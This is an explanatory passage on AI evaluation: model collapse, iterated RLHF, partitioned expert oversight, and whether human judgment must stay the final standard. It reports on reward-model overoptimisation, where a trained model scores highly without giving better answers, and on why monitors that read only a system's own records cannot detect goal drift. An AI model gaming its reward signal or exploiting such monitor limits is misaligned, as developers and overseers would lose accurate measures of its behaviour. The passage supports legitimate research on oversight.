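Researchers have studied a similar build-up of error in text and image generators since 2023, under the name "model collapse". Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on a collection of human-written text. They had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. It worsened from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original text, but only slightly when each generation's training included a random 10% of it. (The comparison isn't clean, because the models that kept 10% also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five.)

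Rare material disappeared first. If a kind of sentence is so rare that a dataset would contain less than one example on average, the dataset may well have none, and then no later model can learn it. An evaluator trained on its predecessor's grades could similarly lose the ability to catch rare mistakes.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, showed that much depends on whether new data replace the old data or join them. They analysed a chain of simple statistical models, each fitted to data from its predecessors. If c is the first model's squared error, then after n generations:

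- replacing the data gives an error of c × n
- keeping all the data gives c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds 1.645c

If the first generation adds c to the squared error, the total after 20 generations is 20c when each model sees only its predecessor's data, but about 1.6c when each new batch is added to all the earlier data. The error stays bounded in the second case because the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so its noise adds only c/n² to the squared error. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) also finds that error grows in proportion to the number of generations in the first case.

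The experiments mostly agreed. For language models trained on children's stories, replacing the data raised the error at every model size, while keeping all the data left the error the same or lowered it. A model that generates molecular shapes showed a similar pattern over eight generations. For pictures of faces, the error rose even when the researchers kept all the data, though much more slowly than when they replaced it, and details such as glasses tended to disappear.

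In this set-up, nobody supplied any new human data after the start. The original data made up only a twentieth of the total by the 20th generation but still helped keep the error bounded. A company can therefore limit inherited error cheaply by never discarding its old human grades. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume the truth never changes. If the company shortens its refund window, an evaluator trained on the old grades will apply the wrong rule, and only new grades can correct it.

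Researchers disagree about how much human data is enough. *Position* (2025), a paper on what people mean by model collapse, notes that in some models a constant share of real data is sufficient to keep error bounded but not necessary, since error can stay bounded while that share falls towards zero. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves for a simple statistical model that even a small fixed share of poor synthetic data stops the error from falling as the dataset grows. These results are compatible, because a bounded error may still be too large.

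Recent papers don't agree on a figure either. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% of real data makes a qualitative difference, while *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse typically appears within a few generations if too little fresh real data enters each one. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), the outcome also depends on how good the first model was and how the amount of training data changes over time. A company can't look up its w in these papers, so it would have to estimate it from its own repairs.

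A human check is more like a filter than a store of old data, because people accept or reject what a model has produced. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied repeated training in which a verifier, either a person or a better model, answers only yes or no to each example. In one experiment, they trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own output. Its digits degenerated without the filter, but with it they became clearer and looked comparable to those of a generator trained on 60,000 real images.

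But the improvement has a limit. Yi and colleagues proved for a simple statistical model that repeated training converges on the verifier's beliefs. A stricter verifier changes the speed of convergence but not the endpoint. Unless the verifier is unbiased, the early gains level off and may reverse, much as the human error b sets a floor in the simple model above.

### Retraining reward models on new preferences

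A reward model is an AI evaluator whose scores developers use to train another model. The trained model may learn to score highly without giving better answers, for example by writing longer ones. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Overoptimisation weakens the third premise because training pushes the model towards answers unlike the ones people used to check the evaluator against their own judgment.

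Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether repeated labelling prevents it. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Each of their four rounds had the same steps:

1. A small language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A labeller chose the better answer in each pair.
3. A new reward model learned from those choices.
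4. The language model trained on the reward model's scores.

The labeller was a much larger AI model that stood in for people, and its scores measured whether the answers had really improved. In the first round, training for too long pushed those scores below zero. By the fourth round, they stayed positive after long training, provided the language model had started afresh each round. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth whatever the researchers tried.

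The reward model worked best when trained on labels from every round so far. But training it on labels from the latest round alone also prevented the collapse, even though that round had no more labels than the first. This is good evidence that recent labels help because they cover what the system does now, not only because they add to the total.

Starting afresh also mattered. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's language model, it overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover, despite the new reward models. A company that trains its chatbot on an evaluator's grades would have the same problem after a failed check. Besides repairing the evaluator, the company may also have to return to a version of the chatbot from before the faulty grades.

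The experiment used very small models and a labeller that never got tired, changed its mind or followed a new policy. It therefore shows what recent labels can do when the standard is stable, but real graders' standards often change.

### Tasks that no single person can judge

Some tasks require more knowledge than any one grader has. In Recchia and colleagues' study, extra time and money did little to make up for that. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) suggest asking experts only what they can answer from their own field.

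Suppose an AI has to choose among four diagnoses for a patient, each from a different branch of medicine. The hospital picks one of the four branches at random and asks a specialist in it whether the case belongs to their field. If a cardiologist says no, that rules out the heart disease, and the cardiologist doesn't have to know which of the other three diagnoses is right. If the cardiologist says yes, the hospital has an ordinary label, which is the correct diagnosis.

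The cases in which the specialist said no are enough to estimate the AI's accuracy, A. Let K be the number of options and q the share of these cases in which the AI avoided the ruled-out option. An AI that is right always avoids it. An AI that is wrong has picked one of K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of them, so it hits the ruled-out one with probability 1/(K − 1). Therefore:

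q = 1 − (1 − A) / (K − 1)

and solving for A gives:

A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four options and a q of 0.90, accuracy is 3 × 0.90 − 2, or 70%. Each "no" contains less information than an ordinary label, so the method needs more of them. To match the precision of n ordinary labels, it takes n × [1 + (K − 2)/A]. For an AI that is right 70% of the time:

| | 4 options | 16 options |
|---|---|---|
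| Share of ruled-out options the AI avoids | 90% | 98% |
| Change in estimated accuracy if that share is off by one point | 3 points | 15 points |
| Specialists' "no" answers that equal 300 ordinary labels | about 1,160 | 6,300 |

Yin and colleagues tested the formula on questions with known answers and used those answers to simulate the specialists' replies. On questions from a medical licensing exam, the formula used 300 "no" answers per run and estimated a small OpenAI model's accuracy at 92.7% on average, the same as the full answer key gave. The method did badly on 496 Japanese financial reports that the AI had to sort into 16 industries. It estimated an accuracy of 11%, with a standard deviation of 16 points, while ordinary labels gave 19%. Combining both kinds of label usually gave the steadiest estimates.

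The simulated specialists never made mistakes, and even a few mistakes matter when there are many options. If real specialists wrongly said no to one in ten of the cases that belong to their field, then with 16 options, the estimated accuracy of an AI that is right 70% of the time would fall to about 63%. Fields can also overlap, and many tasks don't come with a list of options.

For that last reason, the formula can't directly measure an evaluator that passes or fails free-text answers. The specialists' replies can still expose its mistakes. If it passes a diagnosis that the cardiologist has correctly ruled out, it has missed an error. But it may also be wrong to pass a diagnosis that no specialist objects to.

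### Whether people must remain the final standard

Li, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) argue in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that human judgment is a structural requirement for AI systems that serve human purposes. The paper starts with a limit on automatic monitoring. A monitor that reads only a system's own records must give the same verdict whenever the records are the same, even if the system has drifted from its goal in only one case. For example, a reference in a scientific paper looks the same whether or not the cited work exists. More monitors reading the same text wouldn't help, so someone or something has to search the literature.

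No method can always tell, before a system goes into use, whether it will keep its goal. Li and colleagues imagine systems that each simulate a computer program and switch goals if the program ever stops. A method that could always tell whether such a system will keep its goal could also tell whether any given program will stop, which Alan Turing proved no method can do for every program. Checks therefore have to continue while the system runs.

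To decide how often humans should check, let p be the lowest probability that a step is right when all earlier steps were right, and let τ be the required probability that every step between two checks is right. The largest number of steps allowed between checks is then ln τ / ln p, rounded down. If p is 0.95 and τ is 0.5, the limit is 13 steps.

The quality of the checks matters as much as their spacing. A task of 100 steps needs eight such checks. If each check corrects 99% of the runs that have gone wrong, the chance that at least one leaves an error uncorrected is at most 3.8%. If each corrects only 80%, that limit rises to 56%.

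None of this requires a person to do the checking. A database can confirm that a cited paper exists, and Li and colleagues accept that companies can automate routine checks once they have validated them. In their argument, people are indispensable because someone must have the authority to set and change the system's goal. This follows almost directly from the assumption that the system serves human purposes. The need for that authority is a good reason to have a manager approve the refund policy, but a much weaker reason to have support agents grade 300 answers.

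The opposing view is that once an AI judges better than the human graders, their grades are no longer a good standard for it. A human check would then mark the evaluator down where it was right and the graders were wrong, and each correction based on that check would make it less accurate. AI already judges better than some graders, such as the crowd workers in the Google DeepMind study of fact-checking. Retraining that study's AI rater to match the workers' majority vote would probably have made it less accurate, since training of the kind Yi and colleagues studied converges on the verifier's beliefs, including the mistaken ones.

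Human work isn't always the best training material either. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified selection of model-written data was sometimes more useful than a full human-written dataset. OpenAI notes in an article on coding evaluations that tests written by people can be too strict, because the programmer wrote them to confirm one particular change, not to accept every valid solution. It adds that such flaws have recently become easier to detect.

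Giving people an AI assistant doesn't remove the difficulty. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

But showing that an AI is a better judge than the graders requires a standard independent of both. The Google DeepMind researchers had an answer key, a hospital may have biopsy results, and a mathematician may have a program that checks proofs. Where such a standard exists, the company should test both the evaluator and the graders against it. If the company uses a stronger AI as the standard instead, that AI needs its own check. In the simple model, an evaluator's error levels off only relative to its standard, so if the stronger AI's error grows with each generation, the evaluator's error will too.

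The answer to other questions is whatever the responsible people decide. An AI may apply a 14-day refund window more consistently than any support agent, but it can't discover whether the company ought to make an exception for bereaved customers. The evaluator can learn what the company wants from human grades on such cases, provided the graders have the authority to decide.

The company can find out when its human graders are less accurate than the AI evaluator. When the two disagree on a pass/fail item, exactly one is right. An adjudicator can settle these disputes without knowing which verdict came from the evaluator. If the adjudicator sides with the evaluator in more than half of them, the evaluator is more accurate on that sample. For example, if the two disagree on 30 of 300 answers and the adjudicator sides with the evaluator on 20, the evaluator is right on 10 more answers than the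 graders, a lead of 3.3 percentage points. If both were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 10% of the time, so the company should wait for a second check before it acts.

If the result holds up, the company can stop using ordinary graders as the standard and spend the money on adjudicators, who would review the disputed answers and a random sample of the undisputed ones. This works as long as the adjudicators can tell who is right. Once they can't, a passed check shows only that the evaluator and the graders agree, and the company has to rely on later outcomes or on specialists who can at least rule out some answers.
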